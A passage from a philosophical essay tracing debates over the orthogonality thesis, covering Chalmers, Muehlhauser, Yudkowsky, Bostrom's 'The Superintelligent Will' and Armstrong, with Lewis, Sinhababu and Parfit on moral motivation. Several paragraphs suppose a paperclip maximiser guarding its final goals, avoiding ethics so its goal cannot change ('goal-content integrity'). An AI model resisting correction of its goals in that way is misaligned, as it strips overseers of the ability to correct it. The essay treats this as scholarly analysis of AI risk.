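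Chalmers then gave several ways to resist this conclusion. Intelligence might not bring rationality. Kant's kind of rationality might have morality built into it, in which case a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in that sense. Intelligence might also limit values without favouring moral ones, for example by ruling out inconsistent goals but allowing the goal of making paperclips. Or Kant might have been wrong. Chalmers was more sympathetic to Hume but said he could not be certain.

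Chalmers was discussing whether reason can require new desires, which Smith and Korsgaard had debated in much more detail. His suggestion that Kantian rationality may already contain morality is half of the dilemma that Lenman had put to Smith in 1999. He did not discuss whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves, so he neither strengthened nor weakened the motivating-belief objection. But in about a page, he stated the opposing view fairly and identified the step from intelligence to rationality as a weak point.

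In a footnote, he considered machines built on Hume's model, whose goals are separate from their reasoning about facts and means. He thought such machines were certainly possible, "at least in limited systems", but doubted that all AIs would be like this, and was not sure that humans are. A defender of the orthogonality thesis needs only the claim that such machines are possible, but needs it without the restriction to limited systems, because the dispute is about machines with almost no limits.

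Elsewhere in the paper Chalmers defined a relation that lets us state the Kantian hope exactly. Suppose G measures a system's intelligence and H measures how moral it is. G "loosely tracks" H in a class of systems if:

for every *y* there is an *x* such that, for every system *a* in the class, if G(*a*) > *x* then H(*a*) > *y*.

In other words, however moral we want machines to be, there is a level of intelligence above which every machine in the class is more moral than that. If the class includes all possible agents, this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a paperclip maximiser could exist above any level of intelligence.

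But Chalmers's argument about explosions required intelligence to track morality only among systems "downstream" from us, those that a chain of designers could produce, starting with humans and becoming more intelligent at each step. Intelligence could track morality among those systems even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because paperclip maximisers might be possible but never appear in the chain. Someone who accepts Bostrom's thesis can therefore still hope for a morality explosion, but they would need a reason to expect one from how people and machines will actually design their successors, and Kant does not provide that reason.

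Other philosophers were willing to discuss these questions. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers thanked contributors for 26 pieces in a symposium on his earlier paper. Bostrom cited that earlier paper in 2012, but for its discussion of instrumental goals, which almost any agent would want as a means to its ends. He did not use its comparison of Hume and Kant, although that comparison was the published discussion closest to his own thesis.

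A later post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) took that comparison further, suggesting that even if Kant was right that rational agents converge, this applies only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A short-sighted machine might be extremely efficient at getting what it wants without being an agent of that kind. This develops Chalmers's point that intelligence and rationality need not go together. It is a useful reply to Smith and Korsgaard, but less useful for defending Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which plans far ahead.

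### Muehlhauser on the meaning of moral words

*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (Muehlhauser 2011) began with the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls where nobody can hear it makes a sound. The answer depends on whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or an experience in someone's head, and once we have said which we mean, there is nothing left to argue about. Muehlhauser proposed treating moral words the same way. If someone asks whether capitalism is the best economic system, we should ask what they mean by "best" and then look at the facts.

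He used philosophers mainly as a source of possible meanings for moral terms. From Peter Railton he took the idea that the best system is the one a fully informed and instrumentally rational agent would approve of if it counted everyone's interests equally. He quoted Alexander Miller's textbook to explain the dispute over whether moral judgements express beliefs, and referred readers to Stephen Finlay on turning "ought" statements into statements of fact. He also quoted Richard Joyce and David Lewis, who both thought people who affirm moral facts and people who deny them may differ mostly in how strictly they use words.

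None of these citations is about whether moral beliefs motivate. Muehlhauser came closest in a list of things a speaker might mean by "you ought to do X". One entry, which he credited to fellow LessWrong contributor Will Sawin, was any statement that would motivate a person to do X if she believed it.

Muehlhauser did not develop this suggestion, but it could have given him a reply to the motivating-belief objection. Suppose that "wrong" means "bad for the well-being of conscious creatures", which is roughly how the neuroscientist Sam Harris defines it. A paperclip maximiser could then believe that killing people is wrong and have no motive to stop. On Sawin's definition, believing that one ought to do something always provides a motive, but the maximiser's "ought" beliefs need not be about sparing people, and one of them would be "This will produce more paperclips". The objection works only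 if "ought" has a single meaning on which there are truths about sparing people and believing those truths motivates every intelligent agent.

McDowell could answer that ordinary moral judgement already has both features, and that Muehlhauser changes the subject by letting speakers choose their own definitions. Muehlhauser said he would reject any moral facts that cannot be reduced to natural ones, and that the discussion might then have to turn to reductionism itself. He did not pursue that discussion in the post.

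In the comments, a reader new to the site objected that people often argue usefully about whether something is moral, and change their minds, without agreeing on a definition. His example was the growth of opposition to official racism in twentieth-century America. Muehlhauser granted that many people have little idea what they mean by "ought", and suggested that what they say may roughly express emotion. That was a step towards expressivism, which can explain how people with different standards still disagree. However, he had limited the post to people who use moral judgements to state facts.

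The reader's objection resembles both Chappell's complaint about Yudkowsky's theory and Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth argument. The post's 13 references do not include Horgan and Timmons. Muehlhauser had read far more moral philosophy than Yudkowsky but left much the same gap.

### Renaming intelligence

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, came closer to the orthogonality thesis. They thought the word "intelligence" was misleading because people tend to associate it with good qualities such as honesty. They therefore wrote of a "machine superoptimizer", a machine that is extremely capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They argued that a machine's being a superoptimizer gives us no reason to expect it to be honest, decide that it has made enough paperclips, or listen to moral arguments.

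Muehlhauser and Helm were answering J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher who had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than we are. Part of his evidence was that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They replied that this pattern may depend on how human minds and societies work, and that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ. They were right, and Hall's evidence could only have shown that more intelligent minds tend to be more moral, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

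The new word, "superoptimizer", stops people from assuming that a machine is good because they have called it intelligent. It is less effective against a philosopher who thinks moral knowledge motivates, because that philosopher can still claim that a machine good enough at achieving its goals would learn moral truths and then care about them. Muehlhauser and Helm denied this without arguing against it. On this point they restated what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already said.

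They cited many philosophers, but mostly for other purposes:

- They cited Jackson and Railton for the view that morality is part of nature, and Mackie and Joyce for the view that it is a systematic error. A footnote added Ayer, Hare and Gibbard, who denied that moral talk asserts anything, and Moore and Russ Shafer-Landau, who believed in non-natural moral facts. Muehlhauser and Helm mentioned these debates only to say that they would not enter them.
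- They cited Richard Brandt, Railton, Lewis, Smith and others on theories that identify what is valuable with what people would want under better conditions, such as full information. They recommended theories of this kind as a starting point for machine ethics.
- They cited David Sobel, and Sabine Döring and Louise Andersen, when they asked how far people's values would converge under those conditions.
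- In another footnote they said that they tended to prefer a Humean view of ethics to a Kantian one, but praised Gary Drescher for an "impressive attempt" to derive a categorical imperative from game theory and decision theory. (A categorical imperative is a command that applies to agents whatever they want.)

The references to convergence and to Drescher could have led them to the orthogonality thesis. They were asking only about human values, but if Smith's 1994 claim about convergence was right, a fully rational superoptimizer might not keep the goal its designers gave it.

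Drescher tried to derive a moral rule from game theory and decision theory, which are about choosing well given one's goals. A superoptimizer is good at that, so if the derivation worked, a paperclip maximiser might follow the rule without any special moral faculty. Its final goal would still be paperclips, so Bostrom's thesis could still be true, but we would have much less reason to worry about the machine. Muehlhauser and Helm did not say whether they thought Drescher had succeeded.

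They aimed to show that human values are complicated and hard to specify for a machine. For this they needed only enough philosophy to show that simple proposals, such as maximising pleasure, have terrible results when a powerful machine carries them out literally.

### The dispute over mainstream philosophy

In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (March 2011), Muehlhauser told LessWrong's readers that many of their standard views had been standard for half a century among followers of the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine thought philosophy should be continuous with science and that the study of knowledge belongs to psychology. Muehlhauser concluded that readers had no need to dismiss philosophy, but he did not advise them to read Quine. He thought most people would learn more from statistics, AI and cognitive science.

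Yudkowsky replied that agreeing with these views was too easy to count as an achievement. He had rejected libertarian free will, the idea that our choices escape ordinary causation, as a teenager, and he compared doing so to grade-school arithmetic. He thought the difficult and worthwhile task was to explain which brain processes make people feel they have such freedom and keep philosophers arguing about it. He had seen hardly any philosophers attempt this, and according to Muehlhauser, he expected reading philosophy to teach bad habits of thought.

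He also defended inventing his positions first and looking for similar published ones afterwards. He thought the published versions were never quite right for designing a safe AI, and that some wheels are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". Perhaps the best argument for this approach came from another participant, who said that people who work in isolation make mistakes and repeat others' work but also have new ideas, and that engaging with the literature too early can reduce all three. Yudkowsky's post about the tortoise is an example, since it repeated old points but added the case of a designed machine.

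Muehlhauser's best reply was that Yudkowsky was already relying on academic philosophy. Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. This proposal uses reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Muehlhauser also pointed to a philosophy book on overcoming errors in reasoning that read like a series of LessWrong posts, and said it was a double standard to call the posts useful and the book useless. He argued, too, that philosophers could have helped Yudkowsky distinguish two tasks that his proposal treated as one. One was inferring what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. The other was working out what they would come to want for its own sake after reflection.

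That distinction matters for orthogonality because instrumental rationality finds better means to a fixed goal, whereas Smith and Korsgaard claimed that reason can also change the goal.

One reader asked Yudkowsky which philosophers he had studied and what he found wrong with Jackson and Pettit, whose theory was so close to his. It was a good question, because by 2011 Yudkowsky knew that his view resembled Jackson's and could easily have looked up Jackson's critics. Doing so would have led him to Moral Twin Earth, the strongest objection to his own account of "right". His argument about the effort of looking things up is therefore weak here. It is stronger for the orthogonality thesis itself, since he could describe a machine unmoved by morality without having read Brink on amoralists.

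Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser moved closer to agreement. Yudkowsky agreed that philosophers can be useful, but still denied that LessWrong was a branch of mainstream philosophy. Muehlhauser accepted that reinventing an idea is sometimes easier than finding it in the literature, and said their disagreement was resolved to his satisfaction.

### Why few ethicists joined in

In the 2011 discussion where Chappell set out his objections to Yudkowsky's theory of "right", Muehlhauser said he was worried that people so rarely called Yudkowsky's positions plainly false, because he expected many more people to disagree on questions this difficult. Another participant replied that readers attacked Yudkowsky's claims constantly. A third said he occasionally posted links to LessWrong in a chat channel for mathematics and computer science students, who often criticised the articles but saw little reason to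 come to the site and explain why.

Someone then asked what would encourage a professional ethicist to take part. One answer was that LessWrong's audience was large, sharp and serious but, unlike the smaller audiences of philosophy blogs, did not know the standard terms. Another was that ethicists might want to influence Yudkowsky's institute because its decisions could affect the future of humanity. A further commenter pointed out that this would appeal only to the few ethicists who already expected an intelligence explosion and thought the institute could do something about it.

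Chappell made the more specific complaint that Yudkowsky had disappeared from an earlier discussion about consciousness after Chappell refuted one of his assumptions, and had never withdrawn the claim. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had probably thought Chappell was confused and decided not to continue, which is not evidence about who was right. That is a reasonable defence of leaving an argument, but it would be unlikely to encourage other philosophers to debate him.

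These were guesses by the site's readers, and nobody had asked ethicists in general why they stayed away. If the guesses are right, the people best able to defend motivational internalism had little reason to visit LessWrong, so a lack of strong objections there is only weak evidence that none existed.

### Did more citations lead to better answers?

Other early writers on AI did not use the philosophical literature when they discussed the orthogonality thesis. Chalmers named only two philosophers, but he found a gap in the argument that intelligence leads to morality. Muehlhauser and Helm named many more philosophers but did not examine that argument. Chalmers did better because he asked what would follow if his own assumption were false. He was also a professional philosopher and may have known much more of the literature than he cited.

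Neither Chalmers nor Muehlhauser discussed the work of McDowell, Brink or Svavarsdóttir on whether moral judgement motivates, so we cannot judge from their writings whether or how much it would have helped a defender of the thesis. But lack of opportunity is a poor excuse for Bostrom and Armstrong, who wrote for academic journals after Chalmers had raised the question in one.

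## Whom did Bostrom cite, and do his ways around the Humean theory work?

Five of the 22 works in the bibliography of "The Superintelligent Will" are philosophical works on motivation or reasons for action. Bostrom cited three of them in a single footnote as recent defences of the Humean theory of motivation: Michael Smith's 1987 article, David Lewis's "Desire as Belief" (1988) and an article by Neil Sinhababu (2009). The other two are Derek Parfit's books *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and *On What Matters* (2011), which Bostrom used for an example of an irrational preference. He did not cite Nagel, McDowell or anyone else as an opponent of the Humean theory. He discussed the view that moral facts motivate whoever understands them, but cited no one for it.

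A reader who followed these references would learn why some philosophers accept the Humean theory but not why others reject it. This omission matters less if, as Bostrom said, the orthogonality thesis does not depend on the theory. He described three ways the thesis could be true even if the theory is false.

Smith's article supplied the argument from direction of fit. That argument is about what moves people to act, and it does not settle whether reason can require new desires. Smith later argued that reason can.

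### Lewis on desire as belief

In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), Lewis defended the claim that we are "moved entirely by desire". He began with a case that seems to refute it. Your philosophy department must choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe appointing him would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume will say that your belief moved you to act against your desires.

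Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others are cold. You may feel enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague and feel nothing like that about hiring the best candidate. Wanting to hire the best candidate is still a desire, and nobody ever said that only warm desires can move us. This reply helps a defender of the orthogonality thesis, because if desires can be cold, a machine can want paperclips without feeling anything about them. But an opponent may ask whether a desire this cold is anything more than a belief about what is good.

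Lewis's main argument is against one version of that suggestion, the desire-as-belief thesis. According to this thesis, a rational agent desires something exactly as strongly as she believes that it would be good. If A is the thing in question and G is the claim that A is good, the thesis is that:

V(A) = P(G)

Here V(A) is the strength of her desire for A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(G) is the probability she gives to G.

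Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe Lewis's 1988 proof as rather sophisticated, and Lewis himself later called it "needlessly complicated". He published a simpler one in 1996. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) set it out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, the simpler proof assumes that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. They call this assumption Invariance. If the agent learns A, the desire-as-belief thesis requires V(A) to equal the new probability of G, which is P(G | A), the probability of G given A. By Invariance, V(A) has not changed. It follows that:

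P(G) = P(G | A)

This equation has to hold whatever else the agent learns, and it is easy to find a case where it stops holding. Let A be "Meane gets the job" and let G be "it would be good for Meane to get the job". Suppose you think each has a probability of 0.5 and neither is evidence for the other. There are then four equally likely possibilities:

| | G is true | G is false |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1/4 | 1/4 |
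| A is false | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At this stage P(G) and P(G | A) are both 1/2. Then a colleague you trust tells you that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out the bottom right-hand possibility and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. G is true in two of the three, so P(G) is now 2/3. A is also true in two of the three, but G is true in only one of those two, so P(G | A) is still 1/2. The strength of your desire would have to be 2/3 and 1/2 at once. Since you did nothing irrational by believing your colleague, Lewis concluded that the desire-as-belief thesis is false.

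Philosophers had found several ways to resist this conclusion before Bostrom cited it. Broome (1991) argued in *Desire, belief and expectation* that neither Humeans nor their opponents need to accept the thesis that Lewis refuted, and that both should say a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) strengthened Lewis's result but gave his opponents three replies. They could adopt a version of causal decision theory, deny that decision theory can express their view, or say that the result applies only to extremely idealised agents. The last reply is less useful for a superintelligent machine, which may be closer to the ideal than we are.

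Hájek and Pettit pointed out that Lewis's proofs keep the meaning of "A is good" fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, the equation can still hold. But this reply does not much help someone who hopes that a superintelligence will discover morality, because what is good in the paperclip maximiser's sense might then just be whatever leads to more paperclips.

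Later critics have attacked the proof itself. Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance as inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis was using. Roughly, that theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and something you already know is no longer news. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis relied on an assumption that his own commitments show to be false.

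Even if Lewis's argument is sound, it does not refute the third premise of the motivating-belief objection, that knowing a moral truth motivates the knower at least somewhat. The premise does not require the strength of the motive to match the strength of the belief. Lewis's argument also requires the agent to be uncertain about what is good. If a machine is certain that sparing people is good, then P(G) is 1, and it remains 1 after the machine learns A or anything else it had thought possible. The equation therefore never fails for a machine with no moral doubts, which is the kind of machine the objection is about. Lewis wrote that he was upholding Humeanism "against one sort of opponent", and that sort does not include the opponent Bostrom needed to answer.

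### Sinhababu on where new desires come from

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, offered a theory that was stronger than Smith's and better suited to Bostrom's purpose. Its first claim is that an action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy that desire, and no other mental state. Its second is that reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts from something she already desires. Sinhababu called the second claim "Desire Out? Desire In!" and observed that Smith's theory contains nothing like it. Without it, he thought, reason would seem to be the master of the passions rather than their slave.

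The orthogonality thesis depends more on the claim about reasoning than on the claim about action. Suppose a paperclip maximiser never acts without a desire but can reason from "these people will suffer" to a new desire to protect them. It would still act only from desire, as the claim about action requires, but it would no longer be a paperclip maximiser. The claim about reasoning rules this out, because beliefs about suffering alone cannot lead the machine to a new desire. It would have to start from a desire it already has, as when it wants paperclips, believes that factories produce them, and so comes to want a factory.

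Sinhababu says that Nagel, McDowell and Stephen Darwall all accept that action requires a desire, and deny only that new desires must come from old ones. Bostrom introduced the Humean theory as the view that beliefs cannot motivate action because "some desire is required", which is the half of the theory that these opponents accept. He may have meant to cover the other half when he added that for Hume belief and motive are separate, but he did not explain how reasoning could or could not lead from one to the other.

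Darwall's main example is a student called Roberta, who has had a comfortable upbringing and is only vaguely aware that people elsewhere are poor. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from lung disease, low wages and illegal attempts to destroy their union. Shocked, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thought that her vivid awareness of the workers' suffering could produce a new desire that didn't depend on one she already had.

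Sinhababu replied that Roberta's shock is evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer, since people feel dismay when they learn that something they care about is going worse than they had thought. She had rarely noticed this desire because nothing in her sheltered life had activated it, just as someone who cares a great deal about his mother's safety can go for days without thinking about it. Sinhababu then imagined Pinkerton, who sees the same film and pictures the workers' situation just as vividly. Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak, so he looks for a summer job helping the company intimidate the workers.

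Pinkerton shows how the same information can lead people with different desires to act in opposite ways. Darwall could answer that Pinkerton has failed to respond to a reason that Roberta recognised. Sinhababu argues against this answer on grounds of simplicity. Everyone has to admit that hunger, thirst and lust are desires, and that reasoning does not create them. If desires can also explain what Roberta does, we do not need to suppose that she has a second source of motivation.

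Sinhababu said that this argument is about human beings. He did not think the Humean theory is a necessary truth, and he allowed that non-human agents with a different psychology might be possible. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) still presents the theory as the best explanation of how human beings act, think and feel. Bostrom, however, cited Sinhababu in support of a thesis about all possible agents.

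The mismatch matters less than it seems to, because the orthogonality thesis does not require every possible mind to be Humean. If humans never form new desires by reasoning from beliefs alone, then minds of that kind are obviously possible. Sinhababu's argument does not show that such a mind could become as intelligent as we like. But an opponent would have to explain why getting better at prediction and planning should eventually allow its beliefs alone to produce new desires.

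### Three ways of doing without the theory

Bostrom suggested that the thesis could survive the failure of the Humean theory if an agent's standing desires were strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produced. This is a good reply to an internalist who claims only that moral judgement motivates "at least somewhat", but not to McDowell, who thinks that a virtuous person's moral knowledge silences competing considerations. A silenced desire for paperclips would not count at all, however strong it was. To answer McDowell, Bostrom needed to argue that a machine could lack that kind of knowledge.

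Bostrom also suggested that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent might lack the beliefs that motivate. Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, found this puzzling because he thought that skill at means-end reasoning must include the ability to form accurate beliefs. A more intelligent agent would then have more accurate beliefs about everything, including morality. In a LessWrong discussion, *John Danaher on The Superintelligent Will*, he explained that by accurate moral beliefs he meant beliefs that match whatever moral truths there are, and that these truths need not be independent of observers.

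Danaher is right that a planner needs accurate beliefs, but only about whatever affects its plan. A paperclip maximiser must know what steel costs and how people will behave, including what they will do because they think something is wrong. It does not obviously need to know whether those people are right. Some realists think that moral facts help to explain events, for example that a revolt broke out because a system was unjust. A machine trying to predict revolts might then have a use for the concept of injustice. But the best-known philosophers who offer such explanations, including Brink, deny that moral beliefs necessarily motivate.

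Another part of Bostrom's paper could have strengthened this reply. He argued, much as Yudkowsky did with the example of Gandhi and the pill, that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. He called this goal-content integrity. If a paperclip maximiser suspected that studying ethics would make it care about people, it would have a reason not to do so. But avoiding ethics would protect its goal only if it noticed the danger before it had learned enough to change that goal.

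Bostrom's remaining suggestion was that an intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. He wrote that the orthogonality thesis would then be true if someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal. Danaher rightly objected that this little more than restates the thesis. The suggestion also fits badly with Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, because a system that predicts events presumably has states that work rather like beliefs, and one that steers towards paperclips presumably has something like a desire for them.

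An example makes the idea intelligible. Suppose a machine chose its actions by looking them up in a table that listed every situation it could face, together with the action that would lead to the most paperclips. It would do as well as the best possible planner, without any separate beliefs or desires. The table would be far too large to build, but it involves no contradiction. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine of roughly this kind would not be intelligent. Bostrom could reply that he was interested in what powerful systems would do, and that this machine would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

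Bostrom left out the simpler possibility that, even if the Humean theory is false of human beings, somebody might build a machine of which it is true. Like the machines Chalmers had considered in 2010, it would have a goal that none of its predictions could change. An internalist may deny that such a machine has genuine moral beliefs, but it would keep making paperclips whether or not it has them, and McDowell could accept that as easily as Brink could.

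This helps to settle a disagreement among Bostrom's readers. One LessWrong commenter had the opposite reaction to Danaher's. He thought the Humean theory was correct and that Bostrom was drawing a needlessly fine distinction between it and his own thesis. Someone in the same discussion restated the theory as the claim that the thoughts that predict events and the thoughts that motivate actions form separate sets, and thought this sounded much like Bostrom's point.

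Bostrom's distinction matters. If moral beliefs motivated every kind of mind except one, the Humean theory would be false as a general account of motivation, but that one kind might still include a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. The commenters were right, though, that the two ideas are close, since their restatement is nearly a design for the machine Bostrom needed. It is still unclear whether a machine with that design could be intelligent without limit, and none of the works in his footnote deals with that question.

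### Future Tuesdays

Many philosophers think that reason does more than find means to ends, so Bostrom stated his thesis about intelligence rather than rationality. He illustrated the difference with Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, but when Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and thought it irrational.

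Bostrom said that he could remain neutral on whether Parfit was right, "so long as we grant that it is not necessarily unintelligent". In his view, the man might be excellent at planning and still be insensitive to some objective reason. Danaher disputed the point that Bostrom asked readers to grant, and called the move "a dubious definitional game". He thought that if Parfit's example works, it works precisely because people who are very good at prediction and planning could not remain indifferent to their future Tuesdays.

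Parfit's man does seem to plan badly. Suppose he is due to have a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to have a far more painful one on Tuesday instead. When he wakes up on Tuesday, he cares about the pain and pays another £10 to switch back to the mild operation on Wednesday. He has spent £20 to end up where he started, and he could have predicted this on Monday.

A better planner would avoid this, but not necessarily by learning to care about future Tuesdays. As commenters in *John Danaher on The Superintelligent Will* pointed out, on a Monday the planner has no reason, by his own standards, to make himself care about them. It would suit him better to change himself so that he stays indifferent when Tuesday comes. His odd preference would then be stable, and he would no longer pay to reverse his own decisions. This is a case of goal-content integrity, which Bostrom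 discussed in his own paper and could have used to reply to Danaher.

Sharon Street had already separated the two versions of the example in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), which Bostrom did not cite. She observed that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. She therefore imagined Indy, whose indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. Street thought that Indy is not so obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. Richard Chappell summarised and criticised her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

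Chappell replied that Indy may not really suffer on Tuesdays, in which case his preference is ordinary. If he were locked in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. For a fair test, Chappell wanted an agent who is indifferent to Tuesdays as such and whose pain feels the same every day. He proposed a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, during which the agent would falsely believe it was Wednesday, and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that Indy is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all, while choosing Tuesday, Chappell thought, would be plainly irrational.

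Chappell's argument about rationality is stronger than Street's, but his example also helps Bostrom. His agent has the same preferences every day and picks the Tuesday suffering because that is what it prefers. Chappell criticised what the agent wants, not how well it plans. Bostrom relied on this distinction, and the exchange between Street and Chappell supports it much better than Parfit's original example does.

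The argument that the skills of a good scientist should also change an agent's goals faces two objections. It starts from the fact that we think it unreasonable to prefer a theory with arbitrary exceptions to a simpler one that fits the evidence equally well, and suggests that perhaps it is also unreasonable to have a goal with arbitrary exceptions. But someone who prefers needlessly complicated theories will tend to make worse predictions, and her plans will fail as a result, whereas having a goal with an exception for Tuesdays does not make anyone's predictions worse. The argument also would not count against the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is very simple.

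Danaher raised a more general doubt. Bostrom had admitted that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have complicated goals, and Danaher asked why high intelligence should not also be incompatible with some goals. But an unintelligent system cannot have a complicated goal because it lacks the memory, and a superintelligent system has more than enough memory for a simple one. Anyone who expects high intelligence to exclude certain goals therefore has to find a different kind of obstacle.

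### Moral facts that motivate

Bostrom thought that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if every fully rational agent would comprehend objective moral facts, and comprehending them necessarily motivated the agent. His reason was that an agent might plan faultlessly but lack the faculty for comprehending those facts. He added that an agent could be superintelligent without being instrumentally rational in every domain.

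Bostrom cited nobody who holds the view he was describing, although such philosophers were not hard to find. Michael Huemer, for example, had argued in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) that moral judgements can motivate people independently of their desires. McDowell would have been an even more useful source. He thought people gain a kind of understanding from a moral upbringing, and that understanding is close to the missing faculty Bostrom had in mind, so the concession is a good answer to McDowell.

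This answer is weaker against someone who thinks that the faculty for understanding morality is just general intelligence applied to a particular subject. Bostrom said that the thesis could be true if an agent could have general intelligence without that faculty, but he gave no argument that an agent could. His definition of intelligence makes the separation look natural, but a definition cannot guarantee that the two abilities will be separate in practice.

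*The Domain of Orthogonality*, a later LessWrong post, disputes the concession. It argues that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out a large part of the possible pairings of goals and intelligence. Bostrom's graph has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. If every agent above a certain level of intelligence knew the moral truths and always obeyed them, only the goals that morality permits would remain above that level. This would remove a large area of the graph, including the superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

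But the claim that moral truths are self-motivating does not by itself rule out any point on the graph. It applies only to agents that know these truths, and there may be agents at every level of intelligence that don't. Even for agents that know them, a goal is ruled out only if no desire for it could be strong enough to outweigh the moral motive. Neither axis measures the strength of a desire, so two equally intelligent agents occupy the same point even if one wants paperclips weakly and the other overwhelmingly. The post's conclusion therefore requires all four premises of the motivating-belief objection, and Bostrom had conceded only some of them.

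Danaher thought that nihilism, the view that no goal is rationally justified, might support the thesis better. If nihilism is true, and if its truth becomes clearer as intelligence increases, then a superintelligent agent would see that no goal is more rational than any other, and it could have any goal. A reader on LessWrong suggested that such an agent would more probably do nothing. Danaher found this interesting and compared the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it has no reason to prefer one of two identical piles of hay.

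Both of them assumed that a belief about whether a goal is justified would affect whether the agent pursues it. A defender of the orthogonality thesis has no reason to accept that. A paperclip maximiser might conclude that nothing justifies making paperclips and go on making them, because it never made them on the grounds that doing so was justified. Appealing to nihilism is a poor way for Bostrom to defend the thesis, because if the belief that nothing matters could make the maximiser stop, the belief that people matter could perhaps make it spare them.

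### What changed in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom restated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter with the same title as the paper. He left the thesis almost unchanged but dropped the phrase about axes along which agents "can freely vary". He moved nearly all the philosophy into the endnotes, including the Humean theory, the three ways of doing without it, Future-Tuesday-Indifference and the concession about moral facts. There he kept close to the paper's wording and cited the same three defenders of Hume.

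In the main text, Bostrom also suggested that people find the thesis hard to accept because it resembles some long-debated philosophical positions, and that it should seem more credible once readers see that its scope is narrower. He is right about the Humean theory, which the thesis does not need. But his point does not answer Danaher, who had asked whether great skill at planning is compatible with every preference, because that question falls within even the narrower scope.

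Bostrom applies the thesis in a later chapter of the book. He considers giving a machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is, since it would be better at this than we are. So he takes seriously the idea that a superintelligence could discover moral truths. But under this proposal, the machine would look for them because its designers had told it to, and would act on them because the designers had made doing right its final goal.

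## Why did Armstrong set the moral realism literature aside, and what did he argue instead?

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong set the literature on moral realism aside because he thought philosophers could not settle their disagreement by looking at evidence, and he hoped that treating the question as one about computation would help. In comments on an earlier draft, he had given another reason, that philosophers would become defensive if he mentioned moral realism at all. In the paper, he instead described ways to build a highly capable agent with almost any goal. Some of these are a real difficulty for people who think moral knowledge is motivating, while others assume something those people deny.

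### The published reasons

Armstrong acknowledged that the orthogonality thesis is related to arguments about moral realism, but wrote that "we will not address the fertile and extensive literature on this subject". He explained that schools of philosophy disagree about both what moral realism means and whether it is true, and that nobody can currently resolve these disputes empirically. He saw his own question, what motivations we could actually code into an AI, as mainly empirical.

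This is a good reason not to rely on either side of the dispute, but the two questions are less separate than Armstrong suggested. If every sufficiently intelligent machine would learn moral truths and act on them, we could not give such a machine some motivations. To stay neutral, he needed to show that his conclusion holds whichever side is right, as Bostrom had at least tried to do. He also did not treat his question as empirical for long. He described his arguments as "all theoretical", and most are thought experiments.

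His reason works better against someone who objects only that a paperclip maximiser would not *really* understand morality. Armstrong counted an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. We can therefore discover a machine's goals by watching what it does, without deciding whether it sincerely judges anything to be wrong.

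To show how a computational approach might help, Armstrong pointed out that we don't expect a cruise missile's trigger mechanism to block the detonation on the grounds that people will die. He asked whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave the same way. Studying increasingly capable systems might show which kinds of agents can be persuaded by moral arguments.

The trigger mechanism shows very little, since it has no information about people, and no internalist expects a device without moral beliefs to have moral motives. But the question about the smart bomb is a good one. An internalist would say that the bomb starts to care when it learns that killing is wrong, but would then have to explain why getting better at hitting targets should ever require it to learn that.

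Moral realism by itself does not threaten the orthogonality thesis, as Brink's externalism shows. The dispute about moral motivation matters more, and Armstrong touched on it only when he reported that Bostrom's thesis does not depend on the Humean theory.

### What Armstrong told readers of the draft

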